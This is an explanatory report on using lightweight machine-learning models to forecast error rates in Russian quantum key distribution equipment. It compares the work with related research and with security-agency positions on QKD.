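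The figures from the talk support the word "significant" for the fixed model in the statistical sense, if the frames were close enough to independent, but it would be misleading to read it as a large improvement. The remark about difficult conditions fits the two trials, since the gain appeared in the one where smoothing had the worse f_EC. However, two trials that differed in several ways are weak evidence for such a pattern, and the talk included no separate results for periods of drift.

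The Russian abstract states that light models outperform complex neural networks in real experiments, while the English one mentions only their "potential" to do so in real-world scenarios. In the trials described in the talk, only the two boosted models ran on the transmitters. The team compared them with neural networks on recorded data, where their lead over the LSTM was small and may be partly due to different test frames.

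## Does a better forecast make the key more secure?

A better forecast can make the final key longer or let the equipment produce it faster, but it doesn't make the key more secret. The equipment uses the forecast only to decide how to correct errors. It estimates how much an eavesdropper might know from the errors it has counted and the decoy statistics from the same session.

### Two uses of an error rate

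One measurement can serve both uses, which makes them easy to confuse. According to *On the Security of Offloading Post-Processing for Quantum Key Distribution* (2022), an error rate estimated before correction bounds how much an eavesdropper could have learned and can also help the parties tune error correction. The system described in *Modular quantum key distribution setup for research and development applications* (2016) uses the error rate counted in one round to check whether that round's key is usable, and then as the estimate for later rounds.

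The key-length formula shows where each number enters. Makarov, Abrikosov and colleagues (2023), in *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes*, give a version for a single block in a QRate system:

ℓ_sec = m₁ · [1 − h₂(E₁)] − leak − 199.

Here m₁ is the lower bound on the number of verified key bits that came from single photons, E₁ is the upper bound on their error rate, and "leak" is the number of bits disclosed during correction and verification. The last term allows for a one-in-a-trillion chance that privacy amplification fails.

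Neither m₁ nor E₁ depends on the forecast's accuracy. To get E₁, Bob takes the errors he counted in the verified key, subtracts those that empty pulses must have caused, and divides the rest by m₁. In the earlier example, a block of 1.36 million bits with a QBER of 2% contains 27,200 errors, and at least 816,000 of its bits came from single photons. If all the errors were in those 816,000 bits, their error rate would be 3.3%, and subtracting about 2,700 errors from empty pulses would lower it to 3%. The decoy statistics behind these bounds include margins of about 7.3 standard deviations.

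The forecast affects how many bits leak, but Alice and Bob know how many they disclosed and subtract that number, however bad the forecast was. The table compares three cases for this block, assuming no extra rounds.

| Forecast | Sub-blocks kept | Bits left after allowing for eavesdropping | Bits disclosed in correction | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 657,400 | 221,200 | 435,900 |
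| 3% instead of 2% | 50 | 657,400 | 304,100 | 353,100 |
| Far too low for ten sub-blocks, which fail | 40 | 525,900 | 177,000 | 348,700 |

Both bad forecasts shorten the key by about a fifth, but the shorter keys are just as secret. If the parties use extra rounds to recover the ten sub-blocks, they lose time instead of key length, so they get less key per second.

The key could be less secure if the equipment used the forecast in place of the counted errors. Suppose the forecast QBER was 2% and the block's actual QBER was 3%. Ignoring empty pulses, E₁ would be 3.3% instead of 5%. The final key would be about 62,000 bits longer than the measurements justify, and an eavesdropper might know part of it.

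Nothing published suggests that the Moscow models work this way. However, this conclusion is based on the 2022 correction scheme and the published key-length calculation. Nigmatullin and colleagues don't describe how the new models fit into the rest of the key processing. The conclusion applies to these models as long as the equipment uses their forecasts only for error correction.

### Catching a wrongly corrected key

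A bad forecast can also leave Bob with a wrong key that passes every parity check. The parties have to catch this during verification, before they rely on the error count.

Fedorov, Kiktenko and Trushechkin (2017), in *Symmetric blind information reconciliation and hash-function-based verification for quantum key distribution*, describe the kind of check that the QRate system uses. Alice splits her corrected key into 49-bit pieces and reads each as a number, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. She picks a random number k and computes a tag,

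tag = x₁ + x₂k + x₃k² + … (mod q),

where q is the prime number 2⁵⁰ − 27 and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q. She sends k and the tag to Bob, who does the same calculation with his key.

For example, if the prime is 101, Alice's pieces are 12, 40 and 7, and k is 3, the sum is 195 and the tag is 94. If Bob has 41 instead of 40, his sum is 198 and his tag is 97, so the parties notice the difference. These two keys would have matching tags only if k were 0.

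A full block has 27,756 pieces. Two different keys can have matching tags for at most 27,755 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible values of k, so the probability that a wrong key passes is at most about one in 40 billion. This limit depends on the key's length and the size of the prime, not on the forecast.

If the tags for the whole block differ, Alice and Bob compare a tag for each sub-block and discard the sub-blocks whose tags don't match. *Practical issues in quantum-key-distribution post-processing* (2009) describes a different response, in which the parties go back to error correction or abandon the session.

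Checking the whole block first saves key because each tag discloses 50 bits. Fedorov and colleagues calculate that this discloses about 83 bits on average for a block of 256 sub-blocks, compared with 12,800 bits if every sub-block were tagged from the start. In the QRate system, a mismatch in a block of 50 sub-blocks raises the disclosure from 50 bits to 2,550, which is under 1% of the secret key in the example.

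### Does disclosing more make the process "more vulnerable"?

In NUST MISIS's announcement, Tayduganov said that the more auxiliary information the exchange requires, "the slower and more vulnerable the process becomes". Additional information does slow the process when it comes from extra rounds, but when Alice discloses more at the start, decoding usually becomes easier, so Bob may finish sooner.

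The part about vulnerability is misleading if it refers to the final key. An eavesdropper learns something about the corrected key from the disclosed parities, but privacy amplification removes that advantage. If she knows one of two bits but not the other, she still can't tell whether their sum is odd or even. Privacy amplification applies this on a large scale by making each bit of the final key the parity of a random selection of about half the corrected bits. Alice and Bob choose the length of the final key so that she can infer practically nothing about these parities from what she knows about the corrected bits.

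If correction discloses another 10,000 bits, the final key is 10,000 bits shorter. Makarov and colleagues put the total probability that the key processing fails at less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per block, a figure that doesn't include the correction efficiency. Tayduganov co-wrote that paper, so his remark was probably a simplification for the press.

All of this assumes that the parties count every disclosed bit and that the bounds on the eavesdropper's knowledge are valid. A better forecast would not repair a faulty proof of those bounds. *Security proofs for practical QKD* (2025), a review of the methods behind such bounds, identifies gaps and mistakes in existing proofs, including major works on decoy-state BB84.

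### Why a forecast can't identify an eavesdropper

The error rate doesn't show what caused the errors, although the announcement also states that interception "cannot go undetected". An eavesdropper who measured 4% of the photons, choosing a setting at random for each, and sent replacements would raise the QBER by about one percentage point, and slightly misaligned optics could raise it by the same amount.

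A forecasting model can't separate the two causes either, because its training data contain error rates and gains but no labels for the cause of each error. If someone had been listening throughout the training period, the model would have learned the higher error rate as normal and might predict it very accurately. A large forecasting error wouldn't prove that someone was listening, since a recalibration or faulty detector can also change the error rate suddenly.

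The security calculation would attribute the extra percentage point in the example to an eavesdropper and shorten the key, whether or not the model had predicted it. If the calculated key length is zero or less, the QRate system discards the block. The 2016 modular system warns of possible eavesdropping when the measured QBER is too high for privacy amplification, but the warning doesn't establish the cause.

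### A neural network inside the security calculation

Galvão, de Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network for excess noise estimation in continuous-variable quantum key distribution*, propose using machine learning in the security calculation itself. Continuous-variable QKD encodes information in the amplitude and phase of light, and the receiver measures continuous values instead of counting single photons. The sender and receiver estimate how much light the link transmits and how much excess noise it adds beyond the unavoidable quantum noise, then use both figures to calculate how much an eavesdropper might know.

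In this role, an underestimate is dangerous. If the network reports too little noise, the parties make the key too long. An estimate that is accurate on average is therefore not enough, and the method also needs an upper limit that the true noise almost never exceeds. Galvão and colleagues require

P(σ² ≤ σ²_max) ≥ 1 − ε/2,

where σ² is the true noise variance, σ²_max the limit used in the security calculation, and ε the permitted failure probability. They set ε to 10⁻¹⁰, so the limit may be too low at most once in 20 billion estimates.

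Their network has about 4,450 adjustable parameters and receives six summary figures calculated from the signals that Alice and Bob compare. To get the limit, they add a margin to the network's estimate. The margin depends on the size of the network's errors in simulations and on how strongly its output responds to small changes in its parameters. The standard statistical method also adds a margin, which was larger in their simulations. The network extended the range of the link by 6.1 kilometres for 2 million signals, 1.3 kilometres for 20 million and 3.0 kilometres for 200 million.

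In tests with 100,000 simulated links, the limit never fell below the true noise. This is encouraging, but 100,000 trials are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 20 billion. The guarantee therefore depends on the derivation, which assumes that the network's errors follow a bell curve and that its output changes almost linearly when its parameters change slightly. These assumptions matter most for very rare errors, which tests are least likely to reveal.

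Another concern is that Galvão and colleagues trained and tested the network on simulated links with Gaussian noise. They argue that Gaussian attacks are the worst case for this kind of link, and that existing methods can extend the result to more general attacks if the limit is valid. Someone would still have to show that the limit holds on a real link whose noise differs from the simulated noise. The Moscow forecasts don't require such a proof when the equipment uses them only for error correction, because an underestimate there results in lost key or extra time.

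### What certification examines

Even a correct key-length calculation protects the key only if the equipment behaves as the calculation assumes. Certification tests whether commercial systems do. Makarov and colleagues prepared a QRate prototype for certification by documenting the design, looking for weaknesses in the hardware, recommending changes and proposing tests for a certification laboratory to run.

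They ranked each possible weakness by whether it was likely to exist, whether someone could exploit it with current technology, and how much of the key it might reveal. The initial analysis, which they finished in January 2022, found four high-risk issues, three involving the detectors and one involving calibration. QRate introduced countermeasures for all four that year, although tests of some detector protections were still in progress when the paper appeared.

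The proposed laboratory would have five test benches:

- one to measure how optical components behave over a wide range of wavelengths;
- one to test the detectors and the receiver's calibration;
- one to check how accurately Alice's device prepares its pulses;
- one to measure light that the detectors emit;
- one to test whether strong laser light damages the components.

No single security proof covers all the known imperfections. Makarov and colleagues therefore suggest improving the hardware until each imperfection alone would reduce the key rate by less than 1%. They call this a reasonable best practice but acknowledge that they have no strict proof it is sufficient.

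Their security analysis covered the optics, electronics, calibration and operating cycle in full. It didn't cover key processing, which includes error correction and was outside most of the authors' expertise. An evaluator of a system with the new forecasts would want to confirm that the forecasts don't replace measured values in the key-length calculation. Russia's certification procedures are classified, so the public can't see whether they include such a check.

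### Satellite keys and unequal detectors

One high-risk issue in the QRate prototype was that its detectors might not be equally sensitive. ComNews' *Ученые предложили новый способ защиты данных для спутниковой квантовой связи* (November 2026) reported that researchers from NUST MISIS, the Technical University of Braunschweig and QSpace Technologies had proposed a new way to account for this problem on satellite links.

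In *Security of Quantum Key Distribution with Passive Basis Choice* (2026), Ivchenko, Khmelev and colleagues studied a link between the Chinese satellite Micius and a ground station at Zvenigorod, near Moscow. The station's four detectors had efficiencies from 5.4% to 14.6%. In one of the two settings, the detector for 0 registered 14.6% of the photons that reached it and the detector for 1 only 8.6%. About 63% of the key bits from that setting would then be zeros, which makes the bits easier to guess even if nobody interferes with the photons.

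For true single photons, the standard calculation leaves a fraction 1 − h(e) of the key before subtracting the cost of error correction. Ivchenko and colleagues replace it, for each setting, with

h((1 − δ)/2) − h((1 − √(δ² + δ′²))/2).

δ is the difference between the shares of zeros and ones, and δ′ measures how well Alice's and Bob's bits agree in the other setting, after adjustment for the detectors' efficiencies. If the detectors are equally sensitive, δ is zero, δ′ is 1 − 2e, and the expression becomes 1 − h(e) again. Error correction is still subtracted separately, so a better forecast could lengthen a satellite key too. It could not make up for ignoring the detectors' unequal sensitivity.

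A 220-second session produced about 2.49 million bits of sifted key. The new method calculated a secret key of 271,670 bits in less than a second. A numerical method gave 277,100 bits, about 2% more, but took over 100 seconds. An earlier formula, designed for small differences between detectors, gave no key. ComNews described the new method as more than 60 times faster than numerical ones, but the times in the paper imply that it was more than 100 times faster.

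The result has several limits. Ivchenko and colleagues inferred the detectors' efficiencies by fitting a model to the recorded detection rates, and simulated some of the detailed statistics instead of taking them from the session. They assume the efficiencies stay constant and that an eavesdropper knows them but can't change them. They also assume she adds no photons to the pulses and treats each pulse independently and in the same way.

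## How does the work compare with other machine learning for quantum key distribution?

Forecasting the error rate is a small part of the research on machine learning in QKD. *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution* (Al-Kuwari, Alqrinawi and colleagues, 2026) surveys five uses: choosing parameters, detecting attacks, selecting protocols, predicting performance and managing networks.

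The largest part of their survey covers choosing parameters. A decoy-state system needs settings for how bright each kind of pulse is and how often to send it, and the best values depend on the link. A numerical search can find them, but it is slow. Ding and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, to predict the values. It handled 8,000 cases in two seconds, and its settings gave 99.4% of the best key rate. Other models in this group track slow changes in the optics. Jing-Yang Liu and colleagues used an LSTM to predict phase drift, which reduced the time lost to calibration, so their system could make key 83% of the time instead of 50%.

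Some attack detectors use the error rate as a time series, as the Moscow models do. Chou and colleagues detected more than 98% of Trojan-horse pulses (light that an attacker shines into the equipment to read its settings) on fibres of up to 30 kilometres. *Beyond the QBER Threshold* (2026) uses error-rate series to detect several kinds of attack on BB84. A classifier that distinguishes between attacks needs training examples labelled by type of attack, which the Moscow models don't have.

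Nayana and colleagues trained a random forest on about 8,000 simulated records to choose between BB84 and two other protocols. It chose correctly about 98% of the time and took less than a second, compared with 8 to 10 hours for the usual calculation. In network management, one LSTM forecasts traffic so the network can reroute requests before a link runs out of stored key.

The Moscow forecasts belong under performance prediction, although they are meant for tuning the error correction, which falls under choosing parameters. They also fit several of the survey's recommendations. Al-Kuwari and colleagues consider many deep-learning models too demanding for low-power or time-critical equipment and call for light models that run in real time. They also recommend more tests on experimental data, models that keep learning during operation, and shared datasets and benchmarks.

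### Other work on error rates

Three works from 2024 are similar enough to the Moscow project to compare in detail. *Towards Scalable Quantum Key Distribution*, by Al-Mohammed, Al-Kuwari and colleagues, predicts the QBER to set up Cascade, the interactive error-correction method. *Real-time diagnostics on a QKD link via QBER Time Series Analysis* uses error rates and key rates to identify faults. Haiden's bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Development and Justification of a Physical Layer Model Based on Monitoring Data*, estimates the key rates of links in Poland.

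| Work | Data | Model | Result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Mohammed and colleagues | 1,000,000 simulated attempts to make a key | Autoencoder with four hidden layers | More than 99% of QBER predictions counted as correct | None |
| *Real-time diagnostics on a QKD link via QBER Time Series Analysis* | Recordings from two Toshiba terminals on 2 km of fibre, with deliberate faults | Gradient boosting to select 50 features, then a neural network | Average F1 score of 0.89 across nine conditions | Real data, but the model ran on recordings |
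| Haiden | More than a week of monitoring data from five deployed links | Neural network | Average miss of 47 and 68 bits per second on two links left out of training | Real data, but the model ran on recordings |

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Al-Mohammed and colleagues trained theirs on separate simulated attempts, each with its own number of photons, QBER and key length. The Moscow models instead have to track one link as it changes.

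The autoencoder's results are also hard to interpret. A prediction apparently counts as correct if it falls within certain bounds, so the 99% depends on how wide those bounds are. Al-Mohammed and colleagues report a mean squared error of "17%". If this were 0.17, with the QBER written as a fraction, the typical error would be 41 percentage points, so the figure must refer to some other quantity or scale.

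Their main claim is that the autoencoder is faster, taking 4.5 seconds at a data rate of 156 megabits per second, compared with more than four days for the conventional method. However, they simulated these times, because the conventional calculation had exceeded MATLAB's memory limits. They also assume that the conventional method's running time, mostly spent calculating the key rate, grows with the cube of the amount of data. The Moscow system has no such calculation to avoid, because counting errors takes time proportional to the number of bits and its key-length formula needs only a few operations.

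The link-fault study used real equipment, with the researchers recording the Toshiba terminals in normal operation and then introducing two kinds of fault. They sent ordinary data signals through the same fibre, using one laser, two lasers, or four lasers with an amplifier at three strengths. They also bent the fibre into small loops, so that 20%, 46% or 67% of the light escaped. Having both the key rate and the error rate helps to distinguish these faults, because lost light mainly reduces the key rate, whereas stray light from data signals directly raises the error rate.

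The F1 score combines the share of alarms for a condition that are right with the share of cases of that condition that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The model made almost no mistakes with the 67% loss and did worst with one or two lasers, where the researchers had grouped different signal strengths together. Gradient boosting alone scored 0.86, so the neural network improved the score slightly, whereas in the Moscow comparison boosting did slightly better than the neural networks.

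The researchers tested the model on the last part of each recording, so it didn't train on data later than the test data. But the training and test data came from the same link and the same artificial faults, so the score doesn't show how well the model would work elsewhere. The model also has a different purpose from the Moscow models. It is meant to show a network operator what to repair, and it needs the key rate, which is available only after the equipment has processed the key.

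Haiden's data came from working links between Poznań and Sochaczew, which span 42 to 57 kilometres in a straight line and use Cerberis³ devices from the Swiss company ID Quantique. His network estimates the current key rate from the current QBER, the quality of the optical interference, the loss on the link, and earlier key rates. The Moscow models have a harder task because they can't use the QBER of the frame they are forecasting. Haiden left forecasting future key rates to later research.

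The most useful results in the thesis come from links the network had not seen in training. After training on two links, its prediction was off by 53 bits per second on a third whose loss lay between theirs. On a link outside that range, it was off by 332 bits per second, about 12% of the actual rate. Haiden then trained the network on three links that covered the whole range, which gave the results in the table. The fixed Moscow model also became less precise on unfamiliar data, and the Polish results suggest that training on more varied links would help.

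### Reducing the errors themselves

Forecasts help the equipment correct errors but don't prevent them. A companion project at HSE University and QRate aims to prevent errors caused by polarization drift, which a controller at the receiver has to correct. In *QKD key generation control protocol*, Rudavin, Gerasin and colleagues (2021) point out that this correction inevitably reduces the amount of key generated. They developed a calibration method that alternates with key generation in QRate's commercial system, and tuned it for the highest key rate.

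Kupriyanov, Rudavin and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization Drift Compensation for Quantum Key Distribution Using Machine Learning*, use neural networks to operate the controller. They started from a formula that calculates in which direction, and how far, the controller must turn the polarization. The formula uses four QBER values, one measured at the current polarization and the others after a small rotation around each of three axes.

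In the supervised version, the network learns from simulated examples for which the formula gives the right answer. It receives the error rates and returns the controller settings. In the reinforcement-learning version, the network learns by trial and error, first in a simulation and then on the QKD system itself. This version can adapt to detector imperfections that the formula leaves out, and nobody has to calibrate the controller beforehand.

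In a 2024 talk, Kupriyanov and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning was no more accurate than supervised learning, so its main advantage is that it saves calibration. According to the 2025 abstract, the reinforcement-learning version reached a QBER of 10% in 10 steps, just below the 11% limit for BB84. At that error rate, only about 6% of the sifted key would remain even with ideal error correction, and none would remain with an f_EC of 1.15. The result looks more like a rough first alignment than a setting for normal operation, since QRate links usually have error rates of a few percent at most.

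If such a controller worked well at low error rates, it could add far more key than a forecast. Lowering the QBER from 3% to 2% reduces the minimum disclosure for a 27,200-bit sub-block by 1,440 bits, about 20 times the estimated saving from the better of the two Moscow trials. It also reduces how much key the parties must remove to guard against a possible eavesdropper. The two methods would work together, because each polarization correction can suddenly change the error rate, and the forecast must then adjust.

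### A better decoder without machine learning

Morozov and colleagues, from HSE University and NUST MISIS, improved error correction in December 2025 without machine learning. They worked with a time-bin system, in which a photon's arrival time represents the bit. They sent only zeros through more than 200 kilometres of laboratory fibre for about 24 hours, then only ones for about as long, and counted the errors at each of the two detectors.

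| Bit sent | Errors at detector 1 | Errors at detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.93% | 0.91% |

The choice of detector made little difference, but errors were about two and a half times as common in zeros as in ones. Morozov and colleagues suggest that imperfectly shaped pulses from the transmitter could explain this.

With the average error rate of 1.6%, an LDPC decoder would start from odds of about 61 to 1 that a bit is right, whether it is a 0 or a 1. The separate rates give more accurate starting odds. Zeros turn into ones more often than the reverse, so the odds are about 42 to 1 that a 1 at detector 1 is right and about 105 to 1 that a 0 is. The decoder then gives less weight to the bits that are more likely to be wrong. The change requires three extra calculations when the error rates are first estimated and doesn't slow down decoding.

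The team tested the method in simulations with 528-bit strings and a code from the 5G standard. They kept three of the four error rates fixed and varied the fourth. The new decoder failed less often than one using the average rate in every case where the code was usable, and up to 2.7 times less often at low error rates. The advantage was smallest when the varied rate was close to the average. Cascade, which the team limited to disclosing the same 176 bits, failed more often than the new decoder at low error rates. It failed less often when the average error rate was above about 2.7%, with up to seven times fewer failures.

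The gain might be smaller in a system like QRate's. At the measured error rates, 176 bits is about 2.8 times the theoretical minimum, whereas the Moscow system usually discloses 1.2 to 1.4 times the minimum. Knowing the separate error rates lowers the minimum by less than 2%. QRate's system encodes bits in polarization, so its errors may also be distributed differently.

The method also needs four error rates instead of one. If the parties estimate them by comparing sample bits, they have to disclose four times as many bits. Morozov and colleagues leave open whether the parties could estimate the rates from syndromes instead. A forecast could be combined with their method in principle, but the Moscow models predict only the overall QBER.

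### Do most researchers test only in simulation?

In NUST MISIS's announcement, Derkach said that researchers test most published approaches only in simulations, where they can achieve "formally high performance". Al-Kuwari and colleagues support this in general terms in their survey, writing that much of the training data comes from simulations. Both protocol-selection studies they review used simulated data. The autoencoder and the neural noise estimator for continuous-variable QKD were also tested only in simulations. *AML-QKD* (2026), a more recent framework for adjusting QKD settings, relies on simulated changes in the channel.

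But there are many exceptions. The link-fault study and Haiden's thesis both used data from commercial equipment, and Haiden's data came from an operating network. The survey also includes work on physical links. For example, Hajomer and colleagues used machine learning to correct phase noise over 100 kilometres of fibre. Derkach's own laboratory took part in the polarization project, which trained its models in simulation and then tested them on a QKD system. Al-Kuwari and colleagues don't count how many studies used real data, so "most" is plausible but unproven.

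Morozov and colleagues measured error rates on a real link but tested their decoder in a simulation based on those rates. This is more realistic than inventing the rates, but it assumes that they stay constant and that errors occur independently. The Moscow forecasts are meant for links where the error rate changes, so we would learn little about them from a similar test.

The Moscow project's use of real data is therefore less distinctive than the announcement suggests. Its trials on transmitters are more unusual. The link-fault model and Haiden's network processed recorded data, so their output did not affect a key, whereas the Moscow forecasts helped choose codes while the equipment was running. One of the two Moscow trials showed practically no improvement, which supports Derkach's point that good results on a computer may not carry over to equipment.

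### Why the accuracy figures can't be ranked

The autoencoder's 99% is the share of its predictions that count as correct, so it can't be compared directly with the figure for the best Moscow model, which missed the actual QBER by an average of 9.5%.

*Neural network-based prediction of the secret-key rate of quantum key distribution* (2021) reports a different kind of figure near 99%. For a continuous-variable system, up to 99.2% of its predicted key rates are secure. The other 0.8% are too high, and a system that relied on them would make its key too long. The researchers acknowledge that 0.8% is too large a share by the usual standards of QKD security.

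Even the same measure can't be compared across datasets if one link is easier to predict than another. Suppose the true error probability of a link stays at 2%, and a model always forecasts 2%. Chance alone makes the QBER of a 27,200-bit sub-block differ from 2% by an average of about 0.07 percentage points, or 3.4% of the actual value. The constant forecast would therefore have a lower average relative error than every model in the Moscow comparison, but its R² would be about zero, compared with 0.628 for the best Moscow model.

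The difficulty of forecasting can vary greatly between devices of the same type. On one Polish link, Haiden found a correlation of 0.90 between the key rate and its value ten minutes earlier, but on the next link the correlation was only 0.25. A straight-line forecast from the earlier value would therefore explain about 82% of the variation on the first link and 6% on the second. If one model were tested on the first link and another on the second, any difference in their scores would mostly reflect the difference between the links.

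Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali (2026), in *From Provable to Practical*, propose a common set of tests for machine learning in QKD. The tests would use laboratory and field data from fibre and free-space links, and would measure how well models perform under unfamiliar conditions and with short keys. Besides accuracy, researchers would report the change in secret key rate under matched conditions, the computing time, and the effect on maximum distance. They also call for public telemetry and hardware-in-the-loop tests. With such data, researchers could run the Moscow models, an LSTM and plain smoothing on the same frames and compare how much secret key each yields.

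## Who did the work, what has been published, and is it in use?

The project grew out of the smoothing scheme that Borisov, Petrov and Tayduganov published in 2022. On 10 March 2023, HSE University opened a student research project to use machine learning to improve an existing implementation, presumably of that scheme. MIEM HSE lists Denis Derkach as the project's initiator and leader, and Roman Nigmatullin, then a student, as the only developer.

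The project's stated aim was to use machine learning to predict and reduce errors in quantum encryption. The forecasts predict errors but don't reduce them. The planned inputs were the error rates of earlier frames, the error rates of decoys, and a theoretical model. The later models used more inputs, including gains, which the plan didn't mention and the team probably added during the work.

Nigmatullin presented the results on 22 October 2024 at the conference Mathematical Methods and Computational Physics, at Yerevan State University. His slides are still the only public source of figures for the models. The same seven authors published the journal paper in 2025. Its freely available two-page abstract has subject codes for heat transfer, probably left over from a template, so a search by subject code would miss it. The press release came out in early February 2026.

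### Who contributed what

According to the journal abstract, Nigmatullin, David Kagramanyan, Artem Ryzhikov and Derkach belong to HSE's Laboratory of Methods for Big Data Analysis. Nikolay Borisov, Bella Meretukova and Andrey Tayduganov are each affiliated with both a quantum information laboratory at NUST MISIS and the company QRate. Nobody listed is affiliated only with QRate, and the 2024 slides do not mention the company.

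This suggests that the HSE group built and compared the models, while people from MISIS and QRate supplied the error-correction system and the equipment. That would fit their earlier work, but the team hasn't published a statement of who did what. The slides don't name the maker of the "real transmitters" in the two trials, although QRate is the obvious candidate.

Priority 2030, a programme of Russia's Ministry of Science and Higher Education that supports universities, funded the work. NUST MISIS gives the project number as K1-2022-027 and places the work within its "Quantum Internet" project, led by the physicist Alexey Ustinov. The announcement doesn't include the amount of funding.

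The university's rector, Alevtina Chernikova, says one purpose of Quantum Internet is to move quantum technology from laboratories into industry and develop products with export potential. QRate's export markets are limited, however. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, lists the company as sanctioned by Canada and Ukraine.

### How the press accounts differ from the papers

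The MISIS release mentions a neural network only in its headline. Tayduganov and Derkach refer to an algorithm and a method. The models that ran on the transmitters used decision trees.

The release contains no figures, so its readers can't tell that one trial produced a small gain and the other almost none. Chernikova said the algorithm improves "operational stability under non-ideal conditions". The team has published forecasting errors and correction efficiencies, but no measure of stability, such as how often frames failed or how long the link kept producing key.

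www1.ru, which cites the news agency TASS, described the models more accurately than the MISIS headline did, as "lightweight machine learning systems". But it reported that the forecasts help to choose the best block size. In the published scheme, every frame has the same length, and the forecast affects only the code and its fine-tuning.

The mistake may come from Tayduganov's remark that exchanging more auxiliary information makes the process slower and more vulnerable. In www1.ru's version, smaller blocks have this effect. The article also describes QKD as happening "in quantum computers", but QKD doesn't require them.

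### Has QRate put the forecasts into its products?

No deployment appears to have been made public as of early December 2026. Tayduganov described an algorithm that "analyzes system telemetry in real time", which could refer to use by customers or to the trials on transmitters. Derkach called the method "directly applicable to specific physical setups", which describes what it could do.

QRate's technical director, Igor Pavlov, didn't mention forecasting in his 2025 slides on applications for QKD networks, *Пользовательские приложения для сетей КРК*. This is weak evidence that QRate doesn't use it, because he was presenting uses for finished keys. QRate could also add the forecasts in a software update without announcing it. The company would have little to advertise, because the forecasts reduced the number of disclosed bits by 1.4% in the better trial.

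### QRate and the networks that use its equipment

A research group at the Russian Quantum Center initiated the founding of QRate in 2015. The company makes QKD equipment, random-number generators and single-photon detectors, and it has held a Russian licence to develop, produce and distribute encryption products since 2019. Kupriyanov and colleagues used its QKD-312 system in their polarization experiments, with a separate General Photonics polarization controller.

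In August 2021, MISIS and the Moscow Technical University of Communications and Informatics (MTUCI) launched a pilot network on QRate equipment, which outside organisations could join to develop applications. ICT.Moscow's *A Pilot Quantum Network with Open Access Launched in Moscow* (2021) gives the network's speed as up to 30 kilobits of key per second, enough for more than ten high-speed encryptors. That is about 117 keys of 256 bits each per second. If the 0.9% gain estimated earlier for the fixed model applied here, it would add about one key per second.

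The developers planned to join the lines into a ring, so that a single broken fibre wouldn't cut anyone off. NUST MISIS's *The first open access quantum network launched in Russia* also mentions larger city networks made of such rings, where one node would serve many banks, telecom operators or other customers. QRate and Security Code, a Russian information-security company, worked on the project with the two universities.

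The two companies also supplied equipment for a test at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, where a 5.5-kilometre line over existing fibre connected Terminal F with a data centre outside the airport. Inside Quantum Technology described the test in *Sheremetyevo International Airport, Russian Railways and TransTeleCom Have Carried Out a Test*.

Pavlov said one inconvenience of such systems is that a user has to be near the QKD equipment, in the same secured area, because the key is secure only until it leaves the device. He proposed writing keys onto contactless cards, which a laptop or phone could use to open a protected connection. This would make the keys portable, but their secrecy would also depend on the card.

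His slides also include the construction schedule for Russian Railways' national quantum network, which was to grow from 3,295 kilometres built before 2024 to 15,399 kilometres by 2030. They don't show whose equipment the network uses. In July 2026, iXBT.com's *Магистральная квантовая сеть РЖД получила аттестацию ФСТЭК* (2026) reported that the network had passed an assessment by FSTEC, Russia's agency for technical and export control. Passing allows the operator to offer services on the network.

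The network's plan includes 399 trusted intermediate nodes, about one for every 39 kilometres of line. Each node shares one key with the node before it and another with the node after it, and passes the customer's key along. The node therefore has the customer's key in readable form, so anyone who controls the node can copy the key.

### Why security agencies advise against relying on QKD

Trusted nodes are one reason several Western agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography uses public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems believed to be hard even for quantum computers.

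The US National Security Agency (NSA) doesn't recommend QKD for national security systems unless the technology overcomes the five limitations listed in the agency's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. The NSA first published this guidance on 26 October 2020 (NSA, 2020). The US defence department goes further and currently doesn't allow QKD for distributing keys, according to Britta Hale, who directs its work on post-quantum cryptography (FedTech, *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping*, 2026).

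Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has hardened its wording on QKD. When it revised its position in 2020, supporters of QKD replied through the Quantum Communications Hub (2020) that the change recognised "considerable progress". They noted that the NCSC did not "currently endorse" QKD for government and military use, and hoped that early trials would help. In August 2025, the NCSC wrote in *Quantum networking technologies* that it "will not support" such use. It advises other sectors not to rely on QKD alone, and doesn't accept a QKD system as evidence that an organisation protects its data in transit.

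In January 2024, France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces published a joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*. They considered QKD usable only in some niche cases and not yet mature enough in terms of security. They knew of no QKD protocol that had gone through a standardisation process like the one for post-quantum cryptography, and of no complete, realistic security proof for a protocol in practical use. At least one commercial protocol had turned out to be insecure.

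The four agencies also question the claim that QKD protects data against unlimited computing power. That protection requires a one-time pad, which uses one bit of key for every bit of data. At 30 kilobits per second, the MISIS–MTUCI link would need over nine hours to produce enough key for one second of traffic on a one-gigabit line. In practice, encryptors use each key with an ordinary cipher, whose security assumes that an attacker's computing power is limited.

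### The proponents' reply

Renner and Wolf (2023), two physicists at ETH Zurich, answer the NSA's five objections to QKD one by one in *The debate over QKD*. They tie their forecasts to technical milestones rather than dates. "Medium term" means once cheaper optics and quantum repeaters are widely available, and "long term" means once a quantum network connects universal quantum computers.

| NSA's objection | Reply | When the problem should end, according to the reply |
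|---|---|---|
| QKD doesn't authenticate the parties, and post-quantum cryptography can protect data more cheaply | Any method needs a shared secret or a trusted third party, and QKD has a mathematical security proof | Authentication isn't QKD's job |
| It needs special equipment that is hard to patch | The equipment is a real obstacle, but all flawed hardware is hard to patch | Medium term |
| Trusted relays add cost and let insiders see keys | Quantum repeaters will replace them | Medium term for insiders, while some extra cost remains |
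| Real devices fall short of the theory | Newer protocols will need few assumptions about the devices | Long term |
| An attacker can stop key generation by disturbing the link | A network can route around a blocked link | Long term |

Renner and Wolf accept that special equipment, relays, imperfect devices and blocked links are all problems today. Their expectations also depend on quantum repeaters, which would extend a link without ever holding a readable key. Nobody had yet built a repeater that outperformed a direct fibre, because quantum memories couldn't store a state for long enough.

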